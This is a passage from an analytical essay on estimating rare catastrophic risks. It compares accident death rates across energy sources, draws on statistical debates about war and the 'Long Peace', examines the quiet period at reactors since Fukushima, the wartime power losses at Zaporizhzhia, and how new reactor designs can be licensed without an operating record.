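PSI tries to estimate the tail as well as the average. Its researchers maintain a database of severe energy accidents, usually defined as those with at least five deaths. The database covers accidents in mining and transport as well as at power plants. *Final report on Severe Accident Risks including Key Indicators* (Burgherr, Eckle and Hirschberg, 2011) uses it to compare energy sources.

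For fossil fuels and hydropower, they estimated frequency and severity separately. Accidents had become less frequent in rich countries and more frequent elsewhere, so they estimated frequency from 2000 to 2008 only. Extreme accidents were too rare to show a trend in severity, so they estimated severity from all the data since 1970. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to death tolls above a threshold and used the observed death tolls below it. They set the threshold as low as they could while keeping the results stable.

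There were too few nuclear accidents to estimate deaths per unit of electricity directly from the record, and an accident's consequences vary greatly with the plant's design and location. The nuclear estimates therefore came from a simplified probabilistic risk assessment that covers early deaths and later cancers.

The table converts their results from gigawatt-years (8.76 TWh each) and covers accidents only, without air pollution. OECD countries are mostly rich ones.

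| Energy source | Expected deaths per 1,000 TWh | Deaths in a very large accident |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, OECD | 8.2 | 120 |
| Coal, China, 2000–2009 | 360 | 215 |
| Gas, OECD | 5.7 | 77 |
| Hydropower, OECD | 0.3 | 14 |
| Hydropower, other countries | 240 | 23,000 |
| The same without Banqiao and Shimantan | 110 | 3,100 |
| Nuclear, existing reactor type, Switzerland | 0.8 | 10,240 |
| Nuclear, EPR, Switzerland | 0.001 | 48,800 |

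*(For OECD coal and gas and for hydropower outside the OECD, the last column gives the death toll that accidents exceed once in 20,000 gigawatt-years. For Chinese coal and OECD hydropower it is the largest accident on record, and for nuclear power the largest release the analysts considered credible.)*

Nuclear power has among the lowest expected deaths per unit of electricity, but the largest possible accident. Spada and Burgherr (2023) reach the same conclusion for OECD countries in *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition*, using accident data up to 2020, though they reuse the earlier nuclear estimates.

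The two kinds of estimate are not really comparable. The 14 deaths for OECD hydropower come from its only severe accident in the period, the failure of the Teton dam in the United States in 1976. When analysts simulated the sudden failure of a large Swiss dam, they estimated 7,125 to 11,050 deaths without warning, and 2 to 27 with two hours' warning. If hydropower were judged by calculation, as nuclear power is, the estimated death toll of its largest accident could be about as high as an existing reactor's.

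The fitted tail makes the hydropower estimate less dependent on a single disaster. Including Banqiao and Shimantan multiplies the recorded deaths outside the OECD by 7.5, but the expected deaths by only 2.3, because the fit without them already includes accidents larger than any in its data. In that fit, accidents with more than 3,125 deaths kill 15,231 people on average. For a pure Pareto tail, the average above a level is α/(α − 1) times that level, so α is about 1.26. On that curve, all the hydropower the world generated from 1965 to 2021 would have had about a 5% chance of producing an accident with 26,000 deaths. With only eleven accidents to fit, a better estimate was hardly possible.

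More data do not guarantee a good estimate of the mean. In *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg estimate an average of 41 deaths per severe accident in Chinese coal mining from 1994 to 1999. But the 818 accidents in their data killed 11,302 people, an average of about 14, so their models probably overstate the mean. For oil outside the OECD, PSI's usual method gives an estimate of 173 deaths per severe accident, and a method that reduces the influence of outliers gives 124. They attribute the difference to one disaster, the 1987 collision of a tanker and a ferry in the Philippines, which killed 4,386 people.

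The nuclear estimates have a different weakness, which is that they depend on very low accident frequencies. Even if every expected death came from the largest accident, that accident would happen only once in 1.4 million gigawatt-years for the existing reactor type and once in 4.6 billion for the EPR. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt-year a year, so both frequencies are far below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the level under which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises caution even for estimates of core damage frequency.

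Burgherr and colleagues also list Chernobyl, with an expected rate of 3.4 deaths per 1,000 TWh. This appears to count only the 31 immediate deaths, divided by about 9,000 TWh of nuclear electricity generated outside the OECD. If we add their estimates of later cancer deaths, the rate rises to between 1,000 and 3,700 per 1,000 TWh, or 1.0 to 3.7 per TWh. The upper figure is higher than Ritchie's rate for gas.

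### How deadly accidents would have to be to match coal

Defenders of nuclear power can accept all these corrections and still argue that coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity. Coal kills mainly through air pollution in normal operation, so its deaths occur every year, and its measured death rate doesn't depend on whether the record includes a rare disaster.

But the number of those deaths is uncertain. Ritchie's figure of 24.6 per TWh comes from a 2007 study of European plants, and she thinks the true world average could be four to nine times higher. Estimates for modern plants are lower. In *Health Effects of Technologies for Power Generation*, Hirschberg, Bauer and colleagues estimate that normal operation, including fuel supply and construction, causes the loss of 59 years of life per TWh for hard coal in Europe and 5 for an EPR. Counting ten lost years as one death, they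 get 5.9 deaths per TWh for coal and 0.5 for nuclear power. Ritchie's figure for nuclear power includes accidents but omits routine pollution from the supply chain, which by this estimate causes many more deaths than those accidents.

Deaths from coal pollution, like the higher estimates of deaths from Chernobyl, are calculated from small exposures of very many people. Anyone who counts the coal deaths should therefore be willing to consider the higher Chernobyl estimates.

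If we allow nuclear power 0.5 deaths per TWh for normal operation and 0.03 for past accidents, further accidents would have to kill about 65,000 people a year to match coal at 24.6 deaths per TWh, or 14,500 a year to match it at 5.9. The table shows how often accidents of various sizes would have to happen:

| Deaths per accident | To match coal at 24.6 per TWh | To match coal at 5.9 per TWh |
|---|---|---|
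| 4,000 | every 3 weeks | every 3 months |
| 33,000 | every 6 months | every 2.3 years |
| 60,000 | every 11 months | every 4 years |
| 1 million | every 15 years | every 69 years |

At the past rate of core melts, today's fleet would have about one every ten years. Each would have to kill an average of 650,000 people to match the higher death rate for coal, or 145,000 to match the lower one. Even if Chernobyl caused 60,000 deaths, the five melts so far would have killed an average of about 12,500 people each.

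One can also combine the record's limit on frequency with PSI's limit on severity. Suppose Chernobyl was as deadly as the worst EPR accident, with 48,800 deaths. One such accident in 96,876 TWh gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.7 accidents per 96,876 TWh, or 2.4 deaths per TWh. This is still well below either figure for coal. But the 48,800 applies to one reactor at a Swiss site, and an accident at several reactors near a very large city could be worse.

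Nuclear power would therefore still kill fewer people than coal per unit of electricity even if estimates of its tail risk were far too low. Coal would be safer only if nuclear accidents with hundreds of thousands of deaths happened every few decades, and nothing in the record or in PSI's calculations suggests that they do. The record gives much less support to the claim that nuclear power is as safe as wind or solar, because a single accident with 10,000 deaths would add 0.1 deaths per terawatt-hour to nuclear power's historical average.

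Death counts also omit most of the cost of nuclear accidents. At $6 million per death, the value used by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, the 2,314 deaths at Fukushima come to $14 billion, less than a tenth of their $166 billion estimate for the whole accident. At the same value, coal's 24.6 deaths per TWh cost 14.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If each core melt costs $100 billion, nuclear accidents cost about 0.37 cents per kilowatt-hour at the historical melt rate and the fleet's present output. The earlier figure of 0.24 cents was for a reactor with above-average output. The average melt would have to cost about $4 trillion for nuclear accidents to cost as much per kilowatt-hour as coal deaths, or about $1 trillion if coal causes only 5.9 deaths per TWh.

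## Wars since 1945 and reactors since 2011: what a quiet period shows

No commercial reactor has melted down since March 2011. Reactors may have become safer, or this may be luck. Researchers have debated the same question most thoroughly for wars, whose severity is also heavy-tailed and whose record is also short.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that most kinds of violence have declined. One chapter covers the "Long Peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the near-disappearance of wars between great powers after 1945. Critics reply that the largest wars were always so rare that several decades without one prove little.

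If events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of t years without one is e^(−t/g), where g is the average gap between events in years. A quiet period must last about three times the average gap before this chance falls to 5% and luck becomes an implausible explanation.

### Two thousand years of war deaths

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and estimated the shape parameter ξ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. That is a tail index of 0.67, close to the estimates for the costs of nuclear accidents. The 95% interval for ξ, 1.26 to 1.74, lies entirely above 1, the value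 at which the mean becomes infinite. The 19 largest nuclear accidents, however, were too few to establish whether ξ exceeds 1 for accident costs.

The death tolls are rough estimates. Those for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb drew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates and found that ξ hardly changed, because such errors move a few points sideways on a logarithmic scale.

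The mean can't really be infinite, since no war can kill more people than there are. To allow for this, they scaled every death toll Y to the world population of 2015 and then transformed it:

Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here L is the smallest toll in the analysis (145,000) and H is the whole population (7.2 billion). As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity, so one can fit an ordinary power-law tail to Z and convert the result back. When Y is far below H, Z is almost equal to Y. China's Three Kingdoms wars, the deadliest conflict relative to population, killed 19% of humanity, which gives a Z of 21% of H.

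The result is a "shadow mean", which includes very large wars that are possible under the fitted tail but have not happened. Cirillo and Taleb put it at 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. (Their published parameters seem to give closer to 30 million.) By their formula, about 60% of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that would kill more than 19% of humanity, a larger share than any recorded conflict has killed. They show that varying H between 6 and 9 billion makes little difference. The assumption that the power law continues almost up to H matters more, and there are no data to test it.

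The waiting times are more relevant to the Long Peace. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. At a constant rate, the chance of sixty years without one is 52%. With death tolls scaled to today's population, the average gap is 35 years and the chance is 18%. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change". In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo goes further and claims that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". That is too strong, because an outcome with an 18% chance is still weak evidence of a change.

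### Clauset's simulated histories

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) used a shorter but more uniform record, the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, each of which killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these in the 117 years to 1939 and five in the next 64 years, so the average gap rose from 6.2 years to 12.8.

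To see whether chance could explain this, he simulated histories in which the odds that a war is large never change. Each history kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. 62% of the simulated histories had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. About 11% had a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

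Clauset then continued the simulations beyond 2003, with a new war every 1.91 years on average, and found that the calmer pattern would have to last about another 100 years to stand out from 95% of them. A 2018 University of Colorado Boulder news release, *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII*, gives 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and Russia's war in Ukraine has since killed far more soldiers than the threshold for a large war.

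The 62% is the chance of finding such a calm stretch anywhere in the 181 years, which is the right comparison for someone who noticed the calm first and then looked for an explanation. Someone who already had reasons to expect a change after the Second World War needs the chance of so few wars in that particular period. If 24 large wars fall at random over the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer fall in the last 64 years is about 10%.

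Failing to detect a change also doesn't show that there was none. The chance that exactly five of the 24 wars fall after 1939 is 6% if the rate stayed the same and 20% if it halved. This is evidence for a halving over no change by about three to one, which is too weak to convince a sceptic but should move an undecided person somewhat. Clauset accepts that his test can rule out only a dramatic change.

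His test also covers large wars anywhere in the world, while the Long Peace concerns great powers and developed states. He suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the peace in Europe. An average across all reactors can hide the same kind of difference, if some plants have become much safer and others have not.

The stationary model leads to strange places when extrapolated. In an interview, Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset discusses his median forecast of 1,339 years until a war with a billion battle deaths, 60 times as many as in the Second World War. A plain power law gives nearly the same answer. His fit has a tail index of 0.53 above 7,061 deaths, a level that 51 of the 95 wars reached, so the yearly rate is

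(1/1.91) × (51/95) × (10⁹/7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 0.0005

or once in about 1,900 years, with a median wait of about 1,300. Clauset doesn't offer this as a prediction. He takes the absence of such a war in the past as a sign that the process can't have been stable through all of human history. A simpler reason is that fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800.

### A change around 1950

*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) studied the same 95 wars and did find a change. Clauset had tested only 1945, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* (Røsjø, 2018). The 2020 paper instead used the data to estimate the change-point, the date when the distribution of battle deaths changed, and it used the whole distribution rather than only the largest wars. The most likely year was 1950, when the Korean War began.

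The date is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort, limited to the 51 largest wars, pointed to 1965. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) lists 1939 and 1965 as other likely years in the battle-death data. Adding the frequency of the word "anti-war" in millions of digitized books moves its estimate to 1965. The book data help only if the same shift in attitudes lies behind both series, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

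Nygård told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that wars after Korea have killed a quarter as many people as those before. Cunen thinks this is enough to call the world more peaceful, while Clauset wants to wait another century or more. They may disagree partly because they are looking at different parts of the distribution. Suppose every war shrank to a quarter of its former size. With a tail index of 0.53, the share of wars above any given very high death toll would fall only to 4^(−0.53), or 48%, of what it was. The typical war would be much less deadly, but the risk of another world war would only halve, a change Clauset can't detect with his data.

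*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also finds a change around 1950, along with others around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. This is evidence against a stationary process, but it is only partly reassuring, because the change around 1910 came just before the most violent decades in the record, and a process that has shifted several times in two centuries may shift again.

### Causes as well as counts

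In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, Pinker denies that he extrapolated from the count of wars. He describes the Long Peace as a fact about the past that needs explaining, and argues that luck is a poor explanation because so much else changed at the same time. Developed countries cut conscription and the share of their income spent on armies, and stopped planning wars against each other. States also largely gave up conquering territory. Scholars had noted many of these changes more than three decades earlier, so he thinks nobody can dismiss them as after-the-fact explanations for a lucky run.

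This is the right kind of argument, because evidence about causes accumulates faster than evidence from wars that don't happen. A Franco-German war looks unlikely today mainly because of what we know about France and Germany. But the argument depends on its list of causes, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakened the point about conquest. Clauset adds that some indicators, including military disputes short of war, seem to have been rising, and that the causes of peace can reverse, as when alliances unravel or democracies become autocracies.

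Pinker and Taleb agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Pinker accepts that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from a catastrophic war, and that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. Decades of peace are evidence about how likely war is, but not about how destructive the worst one could be.

### Fifteen quiet years at reactors

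We can apply the same reasoning to reactors. They had run for about 14,600 reactor-years when the tsunami struck Fukushima, and the IAEA's count had reached 20,551 by January 2026. That leaves about 5,950 reactor-years without a core melt. How surprising this is depends on the rate one takes from the earlier record:

| Events before the quiet period | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | Chance of none in 5,950 reactor-years |
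|---|---|---|
| Five melts, treated as independent | 3.4 | 13% |
| Three accidents | 2.1 | 29% |
| Three accidents, less one because the record ended with an accident | 1.4 | 44% |

The last row is the fairest because the quiet period is defined as starting just after an accident. Even if nothing had improved since 2011, the chance of a record this clean would be almost one in two.

The quiet period since 2011 is therefore only weak evidence that reactors have become safer. If they had become ten times safer, the chance of no accident would have been 92%, about twice the 44% chance with no improvement. Someone who thought in 2011 that a tenfold improvement was as likely as none should now favour it by about two to one. For perfect safety, the odds would be only slightly higher, at 2.3 to one.

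By the rule of three, the years since Fukushima alone give an upper limit of 5.0 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. That is higher than any of the rates in the table, and looser than the corresponding limit of 3.8 from the full record, which includes three accidents. The lull would have to last three times the average gap between accidents to make the old rate implausible. With today's fleet, that would take until around 2046 if the old rate was 2.1 per 10,000 reactor-years, or 2064 if it was 1.4.

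The industry has had a longer lull before, of almost 25 years, or some 10,500 reactor-years, between Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the earlier rate of two accidents in about 4,100 reactor-years, the chance of such a lull was less than 1%, or about 8% if one subtracts an accident as before. By early 2011 there was fairly good statistical evidence that reactors had become safer on average, and they probably had, but that average included the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi.

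### Better grounds for confidence

A known change in mechanism can justify more confidence than the lull itself, as in Pinker's argument about war. If engineers have removed a cause of accidents, its past frequency no longer applies. Examples include the modified control rods in the remaining RBMK reactors, higher flood barriers, and backup power that doesn't depend on equipment in a plant's basement. The benefit depends on how much of the total risk came from the old cause. Removing floods like the one at Fukushima would take one of the three accidents out of the record and lower the historical rate by a third. The risk would fall further if the flood protection equipment also helped in blackouts with other causes.

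Precursors can also reveal an improvement much sooner than accidents can. Suppose serious near misses are 100 times as common as accidents. At the old rate of 1.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 80 near misses in 5,950 reactor-years, give or take 9. If both rates halved, the drop to 40 near misses would be clear, but the drop in accidents would be too small to detect. Serious American precursors have fallen by much more than half since the 1980s, which is better evidence of improvement than the lack of core melts, at least for the kinds of failure that produce precursors.

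### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

Some philosophers think a quiet past is no evidence at all about the risk of disasters that would kill everyone, because nobody can find such an event in their own history. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and argued that they lead people to underestimate the risk. Ćirković had set out a simple version of their model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

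Suppose that a supervolcano erupts in any given period with probability P, and that life survives each eruption with probability Q. Among the periods that life survives, the share with an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, so survivors would see eruptions in one period out of eleven. The true chance is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. When Q is zero, survivors never see an eruption, however common eruptions are.

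In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar argument about cosmic disasters. If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any observers will live on a planet that has survived that long, even if most planets like it were destroyed early. They therefore based their estimate on how late the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average.

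Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is irrelevant to estimating risks, because the argument for it takes survival for granted when survival is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare. In the volcano example, suppose that life has survived eleven periods with one eruption, and compare P = 1/2 with P = 1/11. If we take survival as given, the single eruption is about four times as likely under P = 1/2. But the chance of surviving all eleven periods is only 0.14% under P = 1/2, compared with 39% under P = 1/11. Together, the two facts favour P = 1/11 by about 72 to one.

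More generally, the probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, all survived, is

Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The factor Qᵏ is the same for every value of P, so it can't affect the comparison between them, and the best estimate of P is k/n, as for a coin. Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and could have seen it destroyed. She has the same evidence about eruptions as someone on Earth, and it is hard to see why their estimates should differ. On this view, the simple calculation is valid for cosmic disasters too. The universe has gone 13.7 billion years without one here, and dividing that by three gives an average gap of at least about 4.5 billion years.

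*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes the point by imagining a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky permanently green instead of killing anyone. People under a blue sky would have no special reason to distrust their records. Thomas's case seems strong, but he assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence deny this.

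Reactor accidents don't raise the problem, whichever side is right, because even the worst of them leaves billions of people alive to record it. A reactor meltdown in 2018 would have been counted, so the quiet years since 2011 are ordinary evidence, though not much of it.

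## War at Zaporizhzhia and reactors with no operating history

Past accidents are poor evidence about conditions in which reactors have hardly ever operated, such as war. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine has been on or near the front line since 2022. Past accidents are also poor evidence about new reactor designs, which have little or no operating record.

### Twenty-eight losses of outside power

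Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with six Soviet-designed VVER reactors, a type of pressurized-water reactor. Russian forces took it in early March 2022, and it stopped supplying the grid that September. Its pumps still need electricity to remove decay heat. Before the war, ten high-voltage lines could supply it, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. By late 2026 only one line was working, and on 25 November it failed too. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that this was the 28th time in the war that the plant had to rely on its diesel generators.

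Some of the losses were short. In December 2025, military activity disrupted the wider grid and cut the plant off for just over two hours (IAEA, *Update 333*). The 15th loss, in April 2026, lasted about an hour (IAEA, *Update 348*, 2026). But after the only remaining line failed in September 2025, the plant depended on diesel generators for 30 days (Nuclear Engineering International, *Power restored to ZNPP*).

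Another outage began on 20 August 2026. *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), a notice from the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, reports that at the end of that month the plant had diesel for about ten more days and had received none since March. *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026), from World Nuclear News, reports that Ukrainian technicians repaired the line during a local ceasefire and finished on 7 September. The diesel had been estimated to run out only a day or two later. The real margin was probably larger, because the plant again reported more than ten days' fuel in late November, apparently without a delivery in between. By then it was saving diesel by running two generators, compared with eight in autumn 2025, and had switched off all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors.

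Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that 100 tonnes of diesel had arrived by 1 December. The plant's Russian-controlled management said that outside power returned on the evening of 5 December, according to New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026). The plant still depends on a single power line.

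The Zaporizhzhia plant has also lost its main source of cooling water. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in mid-2023 emptied the reservoir beside the plant. Two years later, the IAEA was worried that the plant's cooling channel could run dry as well.

### Why peacetime frequencies don't apply

Zaporizhzhia's first ten losses of outside power occurred over 43 months, an average of one every 131 days. The next 18 occurred over 14 months, or one every 24 days. Extrapolating from the first ten in September 2025 would have predicted about three more by late November 2026, so even within the war, the past rate was a bad guide to the next year.

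Peacetime experience is a poor guide to how often a plant in a war zone will lose outside power. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2024) sorts 10,928 American event records and finds 54 losses of outside power at reactors that were shut down. Zaporizhzhia alone has had more than half as many, and each affected six reactors. The comparison is rough, since American reactors usually shut down only for short periods.

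Russian designers had calculated that loss of outside power was the largest single contributor to core damage frequency at reactors of this type, according to Arms Control Wonk's *ZNPP Risk*. Zaporizhzhia has lost outside power about six times a year. If the designers had assumed one loss every 20 years, the actual rate would be nearly 120 times theirs. The war also changes what happens after the power fails, so multiplying the calculated risk by 120 would not correct it.

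In peacetime, a power cut of more than ten days and a failure to deliver diesel are roughly independent. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, they coincide one time in 10,000. At Zaporizhzhia the fighting can cause both, and they coincided in August 2026. The length of an outage may also depend on strategy. In *Is the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's longest blackout a scheme for Russia*, an article for the environmental group Bellona, Gorchakov (2025) notes that crews had repaired similar breaks within hours. He suspects that Russia let the autumn 2025 outage continue as a pretext for connecting the plant to its own grid. He doesn't prove this, but estimates based on repair times for storm damage would leave out the possibility.

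Deliberate attacks are even harder to put into an event tree, because an attacker may look for the one cable that a plant can't do without. A backup therefore protects less well against someone who knows about it than against a random failure.

Risk assessments usually leave out attacks, as the Reactor Safety Study largely did with sabotage. France's core damage limit for new plants, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, covers technical failures, human error and natural hazards but excludes malicious acts, as Gordon and colleagues note. This exclusion is reasonable because the probability of a war depends on politics rather than on the plant, and an invented number would make the total less reliable. But published core damage frequencies are therefore estimates for peacetime only.

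The war has provided too little data to replace that estimate. Zaporizhzhia has gone about 4.75 years under occupation without core damage. Its six reactors share a power supply, so they are closer to one trial than to six. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 0.6 core damage accidents a year for the site.

### Three weeks instead of five hours

Physics gives much better grounds for thinking the risk is lower than that. The reactors have not generated electricity for more than four years, so most of their decay heat is gone. Gorchakov puts the decay heat in October 2025 at no more than 0.8 megawatts per reactor, compared with about 30 megawatts for a reactor of this size two hours after shutdown.

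Each unit, including the spent fuel in its pool, gives off at most 2.5 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 100 tonnes of water a day. Gorchakov estimates that evaporation would keep the fuel cool for at least two to three weeks if all cooling systems failed. ANVS estimates about three weeks. At Fukushima's reactor 1, fuel damage began within five hours of the earthquake.

The extra time lowers the risk because it gives people more chances to restore power or pump in water. Suppose they have a 20% chance of succeeding on any given day. The chance that they have still not succeeded is about 95% after five hours but less than 1% after 21 days. If fighting cuts the daily chance of success to 5%, the extra time helps less, and the chance of failure after 21 days rises to 34%.

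The plant's operators added some of this margin by choice. They had kept at least one reactor hot since October 2022, mainly to heat the nearby town of Enerhodar and to process waste. In April 2024 they brought the last one to cold shutdown. The IAEA had recommended cold shutdown because it adds several days before a loss of cooling threatens the fuel and reduces the need for water.

A long shutdown also limits how bad a release could be. Iodine-131, the main cause of the thyroid cancers after Chernobyl, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so practically none is left. Caesium-137, which can keep land off limits for decades, has a half-life of 30 years, so about nine tenths of it remains. Restarting a reactor would bring back the heat and the iodine.

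### The drone strike on the Chernobyl shelter

In February 2025, a drone struck the New Safe Confinement, the steel shelter over the remains of Chernobyl's unit 4. The strike started a fire in the outer cladding but released no radiation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Raises Concerns About Safety at Chernobyl*. IAEA inspectors later found that the shelter had lost its primary safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material. Euronews (2025) reported that they found no permanent damage to the load-bearing structure.

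Mukhina (2026), in *G7 pledges 260 million euros to repair Chornobyl's shield*, puts the cost of full repair at €500 million and says the work must be done by 2030, before corrosion sets in. Donors have pledged €303 million, according to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD, 2026).

This one drone strike would appear on a list of accident costs as a loss more than twenty times the $20 million threshold that Hofert and Wüthrich used, but it would not appear in a count of core melts per reactor-year. The wrecked reactor has not run since 1986, so it adds no reactor-years either, although much of its radioactive material is still there.

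### Thirty million reactor-years

New designs lack a record even in peacetime. Their developers rely on calculated frequencies, and the figures that Raju collected for large new reactors range from about 1 to 7 core damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years. Some regulators set targets almost as low. The table shows how long a record without a single such event would have to be to confirm each target with 95% confidence, by the rule of three:

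| Yearly limit per reactor | Where it applies | Reactor-years needed | Time with 415 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Core damage at existing plants in many countries | 30,000 | 72 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | Core damage at new plants in many countries | 300,000 | 720 years |
| 1 in 1 million | Core damage in India and the Netherlands | 3 million | 7,200 years |
| 1 in 10 million | Large early releases in India, from internal causes at full power | 30 million | 72,000 years |

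A new design would have no operating record. Ten such reactors running for forty years without a core melt would only match the record that American reactors had just before Three Mile Island.

Building many small reactors doesn't solve this. Replacing one 1,000-megawatt reactor takes about thirteen 77-megawatt reactors, so reactor-years accumulate thirteen times as fast. But each small reactor has to be thirteen times less likely to melt down in a given year to keep accidents per unit of electricity the same. After the same number of accident-free years, the upper limit on accidents per terawatt-hour is therefore the same for either size.

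Regulators therefore have to license new designs on calculations and tests. Core damage is also an awkward measure for some designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already liquid. According to Gordon and colleagues, the NRC recently adopted a licensing approach that can apply to any reactor technology and uses measures of harm to the public. The long-standing American safety goals, for example, correspond to at most a 5 in 10 million chance each year that an accident's immediate effects will kill a given person living close to the plant. Such measures make designs easier to compare. But they require calculating the radioactive release, its spread and its health effects as well as the accident frequency, and a new design has no operating data for the steps inside the plant.

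Emergency planning is changing in the same direction. Large American reactors need a planning zone with a radius of ten miles. *Risk Assessment of Co-Siting Small Modular Reactors and Microreactors* (Zanardo Rodrigues, Zhang and colleagues) describes newer guidance that bases the zone on the calculated release instead, and cites NuScale's small reactor as a case where the zone could end at the site boundary. A zone that small avoids wasted effort if the calculation is right, but if the release is larger than calculated, people outside the site will have no evacuation plan.

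### Limits on heat and radioactive inventory

Physical limits are the best substitute for an operating record, because they don't require a complete list of accidents. A core produces decay heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. A core with 13 times the power of a smaller one, but the same shape and power density, is about 2.4 times as wide (the cube root of 13), so each square metre of its surface has to shed about 2.4 times as much heat. If a core is small enough or its power density is low enough, the heat can escape without pumps before the fuel gets hot enough to fail.

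Researchers have tested this on real reactors. Zanardo Rodrigues and colleagues cite a 1986 test at EBR-II, an American experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which survived a loss of coolant flow and a loss of its heat sink by passive means, and recent loss-of-cooling tests at the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. These tests are good evidence because they check a calculation of heat flow that should hold every time under similar conditions, though so few tests are almost worthless as a statistical sample. They also provide no evidence about conditions the testers left out, such as debris blocking the path by which the heat escapes.

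The amount of radioactive material in the core sets a firmer limit. A running reactor's stock of iodine-131 is roughly proportional to its power. Three Mile Island's core, in a reactor of about 900 megawatts, held some 2.4 million terabecquerels, so a 77-megawatt reactor would hold about 0.2 million. Even if the small reactor released all its iodine, whether because of a broken pipe, an unforeseen flood or a missile, the release would be about a ninth of Chernobyl's. A plant with six such reactors would hold about 1.2 million terabecquerels, two thirds of Chernobyl's release, so the limit is much less reassuring if one event can destroy them all. The limit also doesn't cover spent fuel on the site, and it doesn't cap the cost of an accident.

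### Component tests and older reactors

Tests of single systems can confirm moderately low failure probabilities. Canada, India and Romania require important safety systems to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and 3,000 tests without a failure would show this. If a plant has two such systems and needs one every ten years, it loses both once in 10 million years, provided they fail independently.

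But if 1% of failures disable both systems, the frequency is eleven times as high. Showing that the share is below 1% would take about 300 failures of one system with no joint failure. At one failure per 1,000 tests, that means 300,000 tests. Engineers can therefore measure each factor in the product fairly easily, but they can't easily show that the systems fail independently, which multiplying the factors assumes.

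Older reactors can supply data on shared parts and materials, as long as developers don't pick only the favourable cases. EBR-II passed its test, but Lévêque's list of core melts includes two other American sodium-cooled prototypes.

The weight given to the design calculation as a prior matters even more for an untried design. If a claimed meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year counts as 10 million reactor-years of experience, one meltdown in the first 400 reactor-years raises the estimate only to 2 in 10 million. If it counts as 1,000 reactor-years, the same meltdown raises the estimate to about 7 in 10,000. A single published figure doesn't show how much evidence it would take to change it.

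### A baseline for fuel-cycle facilities

Where accident data exist but nobody has compiled them, researchers can still do so. Zanardo Rodrigues and colleagues did this for plants that process uranium, make fuel or reprocess it, because developers may want to put small reactors beside them. Their dataset covers 184 facilities in 16 countries, with 3,881 facility-years, 35 accidents and 101 deaths.

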